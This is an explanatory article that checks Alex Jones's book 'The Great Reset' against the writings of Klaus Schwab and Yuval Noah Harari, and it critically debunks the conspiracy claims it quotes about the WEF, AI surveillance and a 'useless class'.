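# Alex Jones on the Great Reset, Klaus Schwab and Yuval Noah Harari

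## Alex Jones, the World Economic Forum and the 2022 book

Alex Jones is an American broadcaster and conspiracy theorist. He argues that the World Economic Forum (WEF) is directing a plan to control people with artificial intelligence (AI) and then to replace them. The WEF is a Swiss-based non-governmental organisation that holds an annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Jones makes his argument most fully in his book *The Great Reset: And the War for the World* (2022). The title comes from a real WEF programme, the Great Reset initiative of June 2020, which proposed ways to rebuild economies after the COVID-19 pandemic. Jones relies mainly on published words, above all those of Klaus Schwab, who founded the WEF, and of the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Readers can therefore check much of his case by comparing the passages he quotes with the conclusions he draws from them.

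### Jones and Infowars

Jones lost his job at an Austin radio station in the mid-1990s and began broadcasting from home through Infowars, a website whose domain name cost him $9. By 2024 he had four studios and a warehouse for the products he sells, according to ABC News' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026). He told his audience that the US government had either carried out or failed to stop the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, Jones said that "crisis actors" had staged the shooting to win support for gun control. Relatives of the dead sued him for defamation and emotional distress, and testified that his followers had sent them death threats and harassed them in person. He lost in both Connecticut and Texas. *Court cuts $50M judgment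 against Infowars' Alex Jones* (Vertuno, 2026) reports that he conceded during the Texas trial that the attack was "100% real". Jones had presented a nonexistent government plot as fact, so his word alone is poor evidence for another. The judgments do not settle whether he quotes Schwab or Harari fairly, which has to be checked against their texts.

Jones is still broadcasting, though no longer as Infowars. In the spring of 2026, a court-appointed receiver in charge of the company's assets stopped paying the operating costs and told Jones to leave the building by midnight on 30 April. Infowars went off the air around 1 May. That weekend, according to Texas Public Radio's *Alex Jones' Infowars site has finally shut down* (2026), Jones launched the Alex Jones Network, which he said he did not own and where he took the title of news director. In September, a press release from Alex Jones Live,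 *ALEX JONES RETURNS TO FORMER INFOWARS STUDIO* (2026), announced that he was going back to the Austin studio that had been the main home of Infowars for over 15 years.

On 21 August 2026, a Texas appeals court cut an award against Jones from about $50 million to about $6 million, because state law caps punitive damages at $750,000 for each plaintiff, but it left the defamation finding in place. The $1.25 billion Connecticut judgment also stands, and the US Supreme Court rejected Jones's appeal against it in 2025. As of late August, the Sandy Hook families had collected nothing, ABC News reported. They have also failed so far to transfer Infowars to a new operator. The satirical publication The Onion wanted to lease the brand and turn it into a parody, but lower courts blocked the receiver from going ahead. By early September, the Texas Supreme Court had refused the families' request to lift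 those orders, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal*.

Jones's politics have also shifted since Donald Trump endorsed his book. Four years later, as Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, Jones said on his show, "I'm 100 percent at war with Trump," according to Raw Story's *Alex Jones declares 'war with Trump' as MAGA's midterm blame game erupts* (2026).

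### The World Economic Forum

Schwab founded the WEF in 1971, according to DW's *World Economic Forum chairman Klaus Schwab steps down* (2025), and led it for more than 50 years. The WEF calls itself "the International Organization for Public-Private Cooperation" and says its mission is to bring government, business and civil society together "to improve the state of the world". The Associated Press calls it "a think tank and event organizer" in a report published by ABC News as *World Economic Forum offers Lagarde its top job* (2026). The Davos meeting draws several thousand government leaders, chief executives, academics, artists and activists. Between meetings, the WEF runs projects and publishes reports such as the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which is based on a survey of over 1,300 experts about dangers over the coming decade.

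The World Economic Forum (WEF) has formal power only over its own affairs. Its board of trustees chooses the chair, and the organisation decides whom to invite, what to put on the programme and what to publish. It cannot pass a law, levy a tax, command a police force or oblige any government to adopt a recommendation. It does have access to people who can do those things, but the effect of that access is much harder to measure. In December 2021 the Dutch government released its past correspondence with the WEF, and some of the papers contained calls for the Netherlands to take the lead in putting the Great Reset into practice. These calls are evidence of high-level lobbying but not of command, since ministers remained free to ignore them.

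Critics who reject Jones's theory have emphasized this informal influence. *Alex Jones Wrote a Book*, a hostile review in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, cites the journalist Ivan Wecke of openDemocracy on "stakeholder capitalism", the view that companies should serve workers, customers and society as well as shareholders. Wecke worries that the WEF's version would give corporations more say over questions that belong to the United Nations and elected governments. He allows that the plans may lack the "malicious intent" that people like Jones see in them. The WEF openly says it wants to bring business into public decisions, so his complaint does not depend on a secret plot.

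Schwab no longer leads the WEF. He gave up the post of executive chairman in 2024, when Børge Brende, a former Norwegian foreign minister, took over daily management, according to AFP's *Davos meet founder Klaus Schwab steps down from WEF board* (2025). He stayed on as chair of the board for another year. On 21 April 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) announced that he had resigned as chair and as a trustee "with immediate effect". In his letter, he mentioned that he was entering his 88th year and gave no other reason. A day later, the WEF disclosed an investigation into a whistleblower letter that alleged the Schwab family had misused the organisation's resources and complained about its workplace culture. A family spokesperson denied the claims, according to Straight Arrow News' *Whistleblower accuses World Economic Forum founder Schwab of misconduct*.

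In August 2025 the board closed the investigation of Schwab. The World Economic Forum (2025) said in a second statement that the board had found "no evidence of material wrongdoing" by him, but acknowledged "minor irregularities" where personal contributions and the organisation's business had not been kept clearly separate. An outside law firm investigated, but the board hired the firm and drew the conclusion. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, became interim co-chairs.

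They were still in place on 4 December 2026, when the board voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank. According to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026), she would start in the second half of March 2027, subject to the bank's procedures. The description in Jones's book of a WEF headed by Schwab has been out of date since April 2025.

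### The Great Reset initiative and the Fourth Industrial Revolution

The WEF launched the Great Reset initiative at an online meeting in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic. The then Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, took part, and so did the head of the International Monetary Fund. Schwab set out three components:

1. A "stakeholder economy", in which governments would adjust taxes, regulation, spending and trade policy to produce "fairer outcomes".
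2. Recovery spending that builds a more "resilient, equitable and sustainable" economy, for instance through green urban infrastructure and through incentives for companies to improve their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record.
3. Use of the innovations of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for the public good.

In July 2020 Schwab and the economist Thierry Malleret developed the proposal in *COVID-19: The Great Reset*, a book that is easy to confuse with the one Jones published two years later. The WEF also chose the Great Reset as the theme of its 2021 annual meeting, which it postponed several times and then cancelled because of the pandemic. Schwab had given every Davos meeting a theme since 2003, and the WEF had been promoting much of the proposal's content (green investment, stakeholder capitalism, new technology) before the pandemic.

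The name "Great Reset" still helped the initiative's opponents. "Reset" suggests that someone is in control, and in 2020 national leaders such as Justin Trudeau in Canada were using the same word about the recovery. The Great Reset conspiracy theory grew out of this, claiming that elites used the pandemic to dismantle freedoms and set up a world government. In some versions, a secret group had created the pandemic, while in others governments had designed the lockdowns to wreck the economy. The broadcasters Glenn Beck and Tucker Carlson were among those who spread the theory in 2020, as was Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at Infowars. Jones's own outlet had therefore been promoting the theory for some time before he published his 2022 book.

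AI is part of the third component. Schwab had introduced the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to a wide public in a 2015 article for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, which described three earlier revolutions. Water and steam power mechanised production, electricity made mass production possible, and electronics and information technology automated production. The fourth, in his account, is a fusion of technologies that blurs the lines between the physical, digital and biological spheres. AI is one of many such technologies, along with robotics, biotechnology, nanotechnology, autonomous vehicles and quantum computing. In a later passage, which Jones reproduces, Schwab calls the Fourth Industrial Revolution "a new chapter in human development" and attributes it to powerful technologies that are becoming easier to obtain and are affecting one another.

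Most of this is fairly loose description. But Schwab is recommending as well as forecasting when he says, in the same passage, that people have the "opportunity and responsibility" to shape the technologies while the revolution is young, along with "more agile forms of governance". Jones's reading of Schwab starts from that recommendation and from the question of who would do the shaping.

Harari, the other writer Jones relies on, is an Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, a bestselling history of the human species, and *Homo Deus*, a speculative book about humanity's future. He has spoken at Davos, and Jones devotes a whole chapter to attacking him.

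### Jones's book

Skyhorse Publishing of New York released Jones's *The Great Reset: And the War for the World*, a 264-page hardback, in 2022. It sold well, making the *Wall Street Journal*'s nonfiction bestseller list and ranking tenth among nonfiction titles at the end of September in The Spokesman-Review's *This week's bestsellers from Publishers Weekly*. Jones said on air that the book was outselling "any Harry Potter book", and that the *New York Times* had kept it off its own list because of who he was. Mediaite's *Alex Jones Boasts About His Book Sales in Bizarre On-Air Rant* compared the Harry Potter claim with *Publishers Weekly*'s figure for early sales, which was a little over 30,000 copies. As far as the *Current Affairs* reviewer could tell, no mainstream outlet had reviewed the book.

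People with far larger audiences endorsed the book, including Trump, Carlson, the podcaster Joe Rogan and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. So did Joseph Mercola, who sells health products online and has repeatedly been in trouble with US regulators over false claims about those products. He praised Jones for "bringing the globalists' plans into the light".

The book's central word is "globalist", which Jones uses to mean a member of a group plotting world government. Antisemites also use the word as a code for Jews. The Current Affairs reviewer found that much of Jones's theorising resembles antisemitic conspiracy theories, but added that Jones does not explicitly promote such theories in this book.

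Jones's *The Great Reset* has an unusual form for a polemic. The publisher promises that readers will hear from the world's elites "from their own mouths", and to a large extent they do. Much of the book consists of extracts from other people's books, chiefly Schwab's, each followed by Jones's account of what the author really means. When Schwab writes about new technology reshaping institutions, for example, Jones says this means "they" want control of schools and medicine. The method's one merit is that it shows readers the source. But the extracts are mostly bland, and a *Financial Times* reviewer had found one of Schwab's books so full of platitudes as to wonder whether a human had written it. The argument therefore depends heavily on Jones's commentary.

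Around the extracts, Jones builds a much wider story that takes in the Trilateral Commission (a private forum for political and business figures from North America, Europe and Asia), central bank digital currencies, climate policy and a Ukrainian government app for public services. He asks readers to imagine a world in which AI analyses their opinions and the authorities can immediately penalise them for "wrong thinking". He also writes that the "most likely scenario" is that the globalists released COVID-19 on purpose, to frighten people into accepting authoritarian rule. These claims differ greatly in quality. The Current Affairs reviewer, who thought the book mostly deranged, still granted that Jones's worry about digital currencies was "not a totally unreasonable" one, since a government that controls such a currency could more easily use it to punish dissidents. Jones's suggestion that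 Russia invaded Ukraine partly to stop the app is much less plausible.

Jones's sequel, *The Great Awakening*, is more cheerful, and its publisher advertises "good news about the failing plans of the globalists". Jones sets out those alleged plans in the first book. Its catalogue summary calls the intended result a "trans-humanist, scientific dictatorship", transhumanism being the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Jones says that humanity is in a war over "the future of human development" and that the globalists are using the Great Reset to "capture control of the human species".

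## How Jones reads Klaus Schwab

Jones mostly quotes Schwab accurately, but his commentary, which he sometimes presents as a translation of what Schwab said, is open to doubt. Three of these translations are easy to check because the originals are in print and Schwab explains what he means in the surrounding pages.

### "More agile forms of governance"

This phrase comes from a chapter summary in *Shaping the Future of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, which Schwab wrote with his colleague Nicholas Davis and which the World Economic Forum first published in 2018. Jones asks what these forms of governance might be. His first suggestion, as quoted in Current Affairs, is "A summary execution by firing squad without the benefit of a trial?" His second is the jailing of January 6 protesters, many of whom, he says, were still waiting for trial more than a year after the event. Jones puts both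 as questions, without quite committing to either.

Schwab had explained the term "agile governance" two years earlier, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016). He argued that lawmakers once had time to study an issue and then design rules for it, but that technology now changes too fast for that. Regulators would instead keep learning about the technology and adjust their rules as it changes. He denied that this called for "frenetic, ceaseless activity", and he wanted officials to have more time to reflect on important decisions. He then listed problems for agile regulators, none of which concerned courts or punishment. They included workers without job security, payments that tax authorities cannot trace, and state monitoring of the kind that Edward Snowden exposed.

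The 2018 summary doesn't call for firing squads either. Right after the sentence Jones quotes, Schwab and Davis list three challenges: to share the benefits of new technology fairly, to manage the harm it causes and to keep it "human-led and human-centered". In the World Economic Forum's *The urgency of shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), Schwab said he wrote the book because earlier industrial revolutions had done the most harm to people "with the least voice or power" and he did not trust market forces to do better this time.

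A serious objection to agile governance, unrelated to executions, is that it gives companies a role in writing the rules for their own products. In the same article, which SHRM PR reposted, Schwab asks governments to find "entirely new ways to create and update rules" and to do so "in collaboration with other sectors". Those sectors include the companies that sell the technology, which have an obvious interest in weak rules.

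### Schools, medicine and movement

Jones's second translation is of a passage in the introduction to the 2016 book, where Schwab writes that governments "are being reshaped" and that the same is happening to schools, medical care and transport. Jones says this means "they just want to control" the schools and the medical system "and your freedom of movement".

In this sentence, Schwab does not say who is doing the reshaping, and Jones supplies a "they". In context, the cause is new technology and the businesses that exploit it. Two sentences earlier, Schwab writes about new business models and the disruption of established companies, where Jones also finds "subtle calls to increase control over your life". When Schwab returns to transport later in the book, he discusses Uber, whose customers can follow their car on a phone, and the growing share of electronics in the cost of a vehicle. On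 healthcare, he discusses digital patient records and data from wearable and implanted devices. Such systems collect a great deal of personal information, and Schwab acknowledges the threat to privacy, but collecting information about people's journeys is very different from deciding where they may go.

But a distrustful reader could find better material in the same book, because Schwab is not a neutral observer. He complains that the world lacks a "consistent, positive and common narrative" about the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and he wants one partly to "avoid a popular backlash against the fundamental changes underway". He also welcomes the use of technology to change people's behaviour for the sake of the environment. His example is Opower, a company that gets households to use less electricity by comparing them with their peers. Readers can learn from the book itself, without Jones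 decoding it, that Schwab, whose organisation has many large companies among its partners, wanted to influence public opinion about changes from which those companies would profit.

### The word "stakeholder"

Jones tells readers to think of "stakeholder" as "a weapon Schwab and company will use" to deprive people of their rights. One passage he cites as proof comes from *COVID-19: The Great Reset*, where Schwab and Malleret write that climate activism, inequality, gender diversity and the #MeToo scandals had drawn attention to stakeholder capitalism before the pandemic. They say companies must now "serve all their stakeholders, not only those who hold shares". Jones concludes that the globalists use all these issues "to create maximum chaos and fear".

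In the original, the issues put pressure on companies. Schwab and Malleret expect customers, investors and employees to punish businesses that behave badly. They mention that Google employees persuaded the company in May 2020 to stop building custom AI tools for oil and gas extraction. They predict, fairly cynically, that many firms will treat workers better only because the "wrath of activists" would cost them more. A few pages earlier they forecast higher minimum wages, proper contracts for gig workers and bailouts with conditions, like the German government's rescue of Lufthansa, which barred the airline from paying dividends. In these pages, company directors and shareholders are the ones who lose some freedom of action.

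Schwab and Malleret treat the outcome as uncertain. They quote the head of Ryanair, who thought the pandemic would put such concerns "on the back burner for a few years".

### What Jones says AI is for

Jones's warnings about surveillance are easier to take seriously than his translations. He imagines the authorities tracking people's every movement and instantly punishing "wrong thinking". AI matters to this scheme because no police force has enough staff to read what everyone writes. A digital identity, an electronic credential that a person uses across many services, would tie the surveillance records to a name. A central bank digital currency, electronic money issued directly by a central bank, would give the government a quick way to impose penalties. Jones believes there is a plan to link people's bank accounts to their vaccination status and carbon footprint as part of a "world ID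 surveillance system".

Jones offers several pieces of evidence, which a reader using the pen name sakusha summarised with page numbers on the book site StoryGraph. In one, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says, "Our goal is to enable all life situations with this digital ID." Jones says a system of this kind "can freeze your account as it sees fit". He also cites China's social credit system, which he presents as a ranking of citizens that can make them lose access to jobs, travel and mortgages. Another piece of evidence is a 2021 article that called America's recovery from the pandemic a chance to improve digital identity.

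The danger is real, and Schwab and Malleret describe much of it themselves. Under the heading "The risk of dystopia", they write that the pandemic "could open an era of active health surveillance". They report that China, Hong Kong and South Korea used phone and credit card data to track people without their consent. They also repeat the fear that such tools will outlast the emergency, as security measures did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and note that an employer has little reason to remove a monitoring system once it is in place. Something close to Jones's scenario may already have happened on a small scale. In June 2022 the BBC reported that a Covid app in the Chinese province of Henan had restricted residents after protests over banks.

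Jones's exhibits do not show a common plan. Fedorov wanted to put public services on a phone, the 2021 article argued for better identity checks, and the Chinese Communist Party wants obedient citizens. Each example shows support for only one component. To show a common plan, Jones would need evidence that some of these people had agreed to combine the components in order to punish dissent. His exhibits are consistent with many governments adopting similar tools for their own reasons.

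If the danger lies in the tools, the remedies are fairly ordinary, such as limits on how long the state may keep data, a ban on linking health records to bank accounts, and a right to go on using cash. Abolishing the World Economic Forum would achieve none of these. Jones seems to expect the authorities to use the new tools against vaccine sceptics, but the Current Affairs reviewer thought it more likely, at least in the United States, that police and prosecutors would use them to keep mass incarceration going.

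### What could count against the reading

After the passage on stakeholders, Jones writes, "The issue really doesn't matter because the answer is always the same: globalism." He means that the globalists will use any issue as an excuse to take control. But Jones also reaches the same conclusion about Schwab's writing, whatever issue Schwab is discussing.

In the 2016 book, Schwab writes that technology may help citizens to escape government supervision, but that the opposite might prove true, with "new surveillance technologies giving rise to all-too-powerful public authorities". A man who was building a surveillance state would have little reason to warn people about it, so the passage seems to count against Jones's reading. But a reader who has learned Jones's method can dismiss the warning as a pretence or read it as a threat. The same reader could have taken praise of surveillance as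 confirmation of the plot, and silence as an attempt to hide it. Because the method can make anything Schwab might write fit the theory, what he did write is not evidence for it.

Even sakusha, who shares Jones's hostility to the Great Reset and calls it "sinister enough" without exaggeration, joked that if Schwab proposed to teach children that the sky is blue, Jones would call it indoctrination. The political scientist Michael Barkun, an expert on conspiracy theories, sees the same habit in conspiracists generally. Whenever a large international organisation makes a plan, however innocuous, "conspiracists interpret it as a blueprint for a global takeover", he says in the Maxwell School's *Barkun Quoted in Daily Beast Article on the Great Reset, Cyber Pandemic* (2022).

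None of this proves that Schwab's intentions are good. Organisations do use euphemisms, and readers are sometimes right to look for another meaning behind them. But readers then need to check their interpretation against evidence outside the text, such as a leaked instruction, a contract or a law. If "agile governance" were code for punishment without trial, we would expect governments that took the WEF's advice to be abolishing hearings. Jones mentions the January 6 detentions but does not connect the American courts with Schwab's advice to regulators.

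A few of the passages Jones quotes need no reinterpretation. Schwab and Malleret write that "acute crises contribute to boosting the power of the state", and that some leaders "may want to take advantage of the shock" to bring in lasting environmental policies. These lines support the modest claim that the WEF saw the pandemic as a chance to promote ideas it already held. Jones makes this claim too, as a fallback in case nobody released the virus on purpose. It is much easier to defend, but it is hardly a revelation. Naomi Klein, who coined the term "shock doctrine" for the use of crises to push through unpopular policies, objected that the conspiracy theory had bastardised her idea. In The Intercept's *The Great Reset Conspiracy Smoothie* (2020), she wrote that it claimed to expose "something no one ever attempted to hide".

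### Wecke and the seat at the table

Jones's argument is strongest when he writes about corporate power. He says Schwab is "counting on the big corporations to function as de facto governments". Ivan Wecke argued something similar, with better evidence, in openDemocracy's *Conspiracy theories aside, there is something fishy about the Great Reset* (August 2021). Wecke's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "stakeholder". Stakeholder capitalism is about whom a company should serve, whereas in what the WEF calls multi-stakeholder governance, the company is itself a stakeholder, with a recognised place in decisions that governments used to make among themselves.

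Wecke traces the idea to the Global Redesign Initiative, a 600-page WEF report that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It proposed a system in which government's voice would be "one among many, without always being the final arbiter". In 2019 the WEF signed a partnership agreement with the United Nations. By 2021, according to Wecke's article on Resilience, more than 45 global multi-stakeholder groups were setting standards or drawing up rules in various fields.

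Digital technology is the case closest to Jones's concerns. In 2020 the UN secretary-general called for a new high-level body on digital cooperation, after consultations that included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the WEF. More than 170 civil society groups signed a letter against it, fearing that the largest technology companies would regulate themselves. Wecke found the same pattern in COVAX, the programme to supply poorer countries with COVID-19 vaccines. Governments provided most of the money, but two partnerships with close ties to drug companies oversaw the work alongside the World Health Organization.

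The word "takeover" in openDemocracy's subheading is too strong for this evidence. The digital body was still a proposal with vague functions, and governments could have refused to pay for COVAX. Wecke also makes the older system sound more democratic than it is, since many leaders represented at the UN have never won a free election. But his main point holds, because the WEF has proposed in writing that elected governments should not always make the final decision, and voters cannot remove a company from a committee.

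Such grievances may help explain the theory's appeal. In *The Great Reset and the Cultural Boundaries of Conspiracy Theory*, Christensen and Au studied media shared on Twitter for the #StopTheGreatReset campaign. They consider the theory "easily debunked", but treat it as a cultural expression of social problems.

### Rectenwald's case from the documents

Other opponents of the Great Reset, such as the American writer Michael Rectenwald, share much of Jones's alarm but argue more carefully. Rectenwald's *The Great Reset and the Grand Refusal* gives page references for most of its quotations from Schwab and describes a mechanism that does not depend on secret orders. Investors and banks score companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record and move money away from those that score badly. Rectenwald calls this a social credit score for corporations. His main example is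 Larry Fink of BlackRock, who told chief executives in 2021 that "climate risk is investment risk". BlackRock managed some $10 trillion, so Fink could back up his advice in a way that Schwab could not. Fink was later appointed interim co-chair of the WEF, which ties him more closely to it than when Rectenwald wrote.

Rectenwald cites Wecke with approval, but while Wecke fears that companies will displace the state, Rectenwald fears that the state will absorb the companies and use their data, AI and 5G networks to monitor citizens. He fears that this state will become global in effect, "whether or not a 'one-world government' is ever formalized". Jones describes plotters who want a world government, whereas in Rectenwald's account something similar could emerge from partnerships and investment rules without anyone founding one. Rectenwald is also more cautious about the pandemic. He describes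 the idea that elites staged it as "speculation", while Jones thinks deliberate release is the most likely explanation.

Jones is not always so cautious. He calls the WEF's pandemic exercises before 2020 "eerily" prescient. He also says Schwab "lauds" technology that could mine people's thoughts, although in their 2018 book Schwab and Davis cite mind-reading machines as a reason to keep technology under human control.

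But Rectenwald names laws, letters and investors, so readers can check his claims, and some of them fail. He writes that ESG investing has "gained the force of law" in the United States, and cites President Biden's veto in defence of a Labor Department rule. By his own account, that rule allowed retirement funds to consider ESG goals; it did not require them to. Elected officials could also still reject ESG policies. His notes record that in August 2022, 19 state attorneys general challenged BlackRock over its policies, and that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, removed ESG considerations from the state's pension investments.

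## What Harari meant by a "useless class" and "hackable" humans

Harari used both phrases in a speech at Davos on 23 January 2020, which the WEF published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). He said that nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption all threatened human survival. He spent the most time on technology because he thought it was the least familiar of the three.

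### The useless class

Harari's example is a fifty-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle. There are new jobs designing software or teaching yoga to engineers, but the driver can't easily retrain for either. If he manages it, he may soon have to start again, because Harari expects a "cascade of ever bigger disruptions" in which the new jobs disappear too. People who cannot keep up would form a "useless class".

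He meant useless "from the viewpoint of the economic and political system". The driver's friends and family would need him as much as ever, but no employer would need his work. Harari said it was "much worse to be irrelevant than exploited". He didn't explain why, but presumably exploited workers can go on strike, while people nobody employs have no labor to withhold.

Whole countries could become irrelevant in the same way if it became cheaper to make textiles in California than in Mexico. Or they could become "data colonies", where someone in San Francisco or Beijing knows the medical history and corrupt dealings of every politician and judge, and so doesn't need to send soldiers.

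Harari was more certain that automation would eliminate jobs than that it would create a useless class. He said flatly that it would soon eliminate "millions upon millions of jobs", a claim that can be tested against employment figures. But he said it was "unclear" whether people could retrain fast enough, and that a useless class "might" result.

### B x C x D = AHH

Harari said that B × C × D = AHH might be the "defining equation" of life in the twenty-first century. B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data and AHH is the ability to hack humans. Harari gives no units, so nobody could calculate anything with the equation, but multiplying the terms implies that if any one of the three is close to zero, so is the ability to hack humans. He said the Gestapo and the KGB would have liked to hack people, but nobody in their day understood biology well enough or had the computers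 and data to do it to millions.

By hacking a person, Harari meant understanding them better than they understand themselves, including their political views, sexual preferences and deepest fears. A system with that knowledge could predict what people will feel and decide, manipulate them, and eventually make their decisions for them. Harari listed these powers in a single sentence, although they are quite different.

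Harari said that the ability to hack humans could greatly improve healthcare, but that in the hands of a "twenty-first-century Stalin" it would produce the worst totalitarian regime in history. He asked his listeners to imagine North Korea in twenty years, when everyone has to wear a bracelet that measures blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity. A citizen claps and smiles during the leader's speech, but the bracelet shows that he is angry, and the next day he is in a labour camp. Harari also warned the rich and powerful people in the hall that they would not be safe either, because Stalin had watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else, and that they therefore had a selfish reason to prevent such a regime.

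Harari thought people could lose control of their lives even without a dictator. Algorithms already choose much of the news people see. Before long, he said, they might decide who gets a loan or a job, for reasons no human could follow. Governments, companies and armies might also re-engineer people to be cleverer and more disciplined while neglecting their compassion. He added that this was "not a prophecy" and that technology "is never deterministic".

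### Jones's chapter on Harari

The StoryGraph reviewer sakusha quotes fragments of Jones's chapter with page numbers. Only a few are in Jones's own words, and none contains his comment on the useless class or hackable humans. According to sakusha, Jones admits that Harari is intelligent and calls his writing fascinating and thoughtful.

Jones complains that Harari never considers whether people like himself, "those who think they know better than others", caused much of the strife in human history. That is a reasonable question for someone whom chief executives consult about the future, but it is separate from the question of whether a truck driver can retrain.

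Jones also attacks Harari's denial of free will. If nobody has free will, he asks, how could anyone be prosecuted for rape or murder? He calls the result "a version of hell" in which everything is permitted. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a court could still lock up a dangerous man to protect other people. sakusha instead objects that globalists who wanted strict control over everyone would hardly want everything permitted.

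The chapter also reprints a passage that counts against Jones's view of Harari. In it, Harari says algorithms may one day make it almost impossible for people to find out the truth about themselves. "For a few more years or decades, we still have a choice," he writes, and he urges readers to use it. After reading this in Jones's book, sakusha began to wonder whether Harari was warning people against the technology.

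The same reviewer thought Harari likes the way the rulers in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* control people through pleasure. In a profile on a University of Notre Dame course page, Harari says readers today often think Huxley's world sounds great, and calls the book "intellectually disturbing" because everything in it is so nice.

Jones is less generous on air. On Steve Bannon's *War Room* on 16 May 2023, he linked Harari, Schwab and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with closed meetings on life extension that "kind of sell this transhumanist idea". He said the wealthy people behind it expected to "basically live forever", according to Media Matters' *Alex Jones says Elon Musk "more and more is joining our team"* (2023). In an interview with Tucker Carlson, apparently from October 2025, he said the globalists want a scientific dictatorship "in their own words" and told viewers to read Harari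 and Kurzweil. Cockatoo's *Alex Jones Warns of the Globalist Death Cult* provides a machine transcript.

Viewers who took this advice would find that Harari writes and speaks about dictatorship as something to prevent, and that he takes a gloomy view of transhumanism. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, he says he doubts that *Homo sapiens* will be around in a century or two. He thinks we will have either destroyed ourselves or changed ourselves into something else, which he calls "an extremely dangerous development". He says people as they are now are better than anything we could design, because we don't understand our own brains and bodies well enough to alter them.

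### "We just don't need the vast majority of the population"

Harari did say that "we just don't need the vast majority of the population", which is probably the most damaging sentence his opponents quote against him. He said it in an interview with the TED Audio Collective, posted online on 9 August 2022. He was comparing the early twenty-first century with the middle of the twentieth, when Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin all needed millions of factory workers, farmers and soldiers to build the future they wanted. Harari argued that the future now depends on advances in technologies like AI and bioengineering, to which most people contribute nothing "except perhaps for their data". He added that these technologies will increasingly make it possible to replace people in whatever useful work they still do.

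Six days later, the sentence was reported under the headline "Yuval Noah Harari spills the beans". The headline came from the writer Leo Hohmann, not Jones, according to a Finnish repost, *Yuval Noah Harari paljastaa* (Hohmann, 2022). Hohmann wrote that Harari had confirmed what "conspiracy theorists" had been saying for years, that the globalist elite want to rid the world of people they consider useless. Facebook users then shared an image with the same headline hundreds of times. Its caption called Harari a "top World Economic Forum adviser", and one user wrote that he was "devoted to slaying future generations".

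The Journal checked the image against the interview and found it misleading. A few minutes after the famous sentence, the interviewer asked whether people should stop treating jobs as the central goal of the world economy. Harari answered that if society saw raising children and building communities as important jobs, and paid people to do them, "maybe these dystopian scenarios will not come true at all". His suggestion of paying people to raise children is inconsistent with wanting to get rid of most people.

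The Journal is a little too kind to Harari, though, when it describes the remark as a warning about a possible future. He said "don't need", in the present tense, and as a statement about 2022 that was false. The engineers developing AI still depended on other people to grow their food, build their houses and nurse them when they were ill. The wording was also callous, and a listener could fairly take offence without believing that Harari wanted anyone dead.

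Much of the misunderstanding comes from Harari's use of "we", by which he means humanity or the economy in general, but which his opponents take to mean a small group of planners. His earlier Davos speech, which the WEF lists as *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018), had already been misread this way. The YouTube comedian JP Sears cut clips from it into a video about Schwab, which made Harari's remarks about what "we" are learning to do to living things sound like a confession by the WEF. Logically Facts' *False* (2022) went back to the full speech, in which Harari warned that "if we are not careful" the result might be digital dictatorships. He wanted rules on who owns data, so that "a tiny elite" could not decide the future of life, but he was also wary of giving governments too much of that control.

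Harari made the remark about "drugs and computer games" even earlier, on 4 March 2015, in a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that the website Edge published. When Kahneman asked about the social effects of people becoming superfluous, Harari said he had no solution. He expected enough food for everyone and thought the bigger problem would be boredom, for which his "best guess" was drugs and computer games. He added that this was already happening and that his answer was "just a wild guess".

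In November 2023 an Instagram post presented the clip as the WEF "telling you what they're planning". Malashenko (2023), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'*, showed that the clip was not a statement of WEF plans and argued that Harari was warning about such an outcome. But he sounds more indifferent than concerned. He also spoke of "useless people" who would be "basically meaningless, worthless", without the qualification about friends and family that he added at Davos five years later.

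### Did Harari advise the World Economic Forum?

There is no good evidence that Harari advised Schwab or the WEF. The claim was common by June 2022, when Mind Matters' *A Great Reset Historian Muses on What To Do With "Useless" People* (2022) called him "a key advisor" to the WEF and an adviser to Schwab. A year later, the website Slay News called him a "top official" of the WEF. *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* (Summers, 2023) reports that the site's only support was a link to his biography on the WEF's website. The WEF has published such pages for people who only spoke at its meetings. A spokesperson told Reuters in December 2022 that the biography "simply means he attended one of our events", and another told USA Today in June 2023 that Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee.

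The WEF has an obvious interest in denying that Harari is an adviser, so its denial doesn't settle the matter. But an adviser would normally leave some trace, such as an appointment, a fee or a seat on a committee, and the people who make the claim have not produced one. Malashenko did not find Harari's name on the WEF's page about its governing structure. The WEF did give him a prominent platform in 2018 and 2020 and has published his articles, so it plainly thought its members should hear him. It printed a notice under the text of the 2020 speech saying that the views were the author's alone.

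The label matters to the theory because it makes Harari's forecasts look like WEF policy. In an interview in May 2023, for example, Harari said that AI, unlike a printing press, can create new ideas and "can even write a new Bible". Slay News wrote that a WEF official had called for AI to rewrite scripture. Kulkarni, a fact-checker at Logically Facts, found that another speech about the dangers of AI had been treated the same way. A post on X identified Harari as "Klaus Schwab's advisor", and social media users presented his warning as a plan to control the population.

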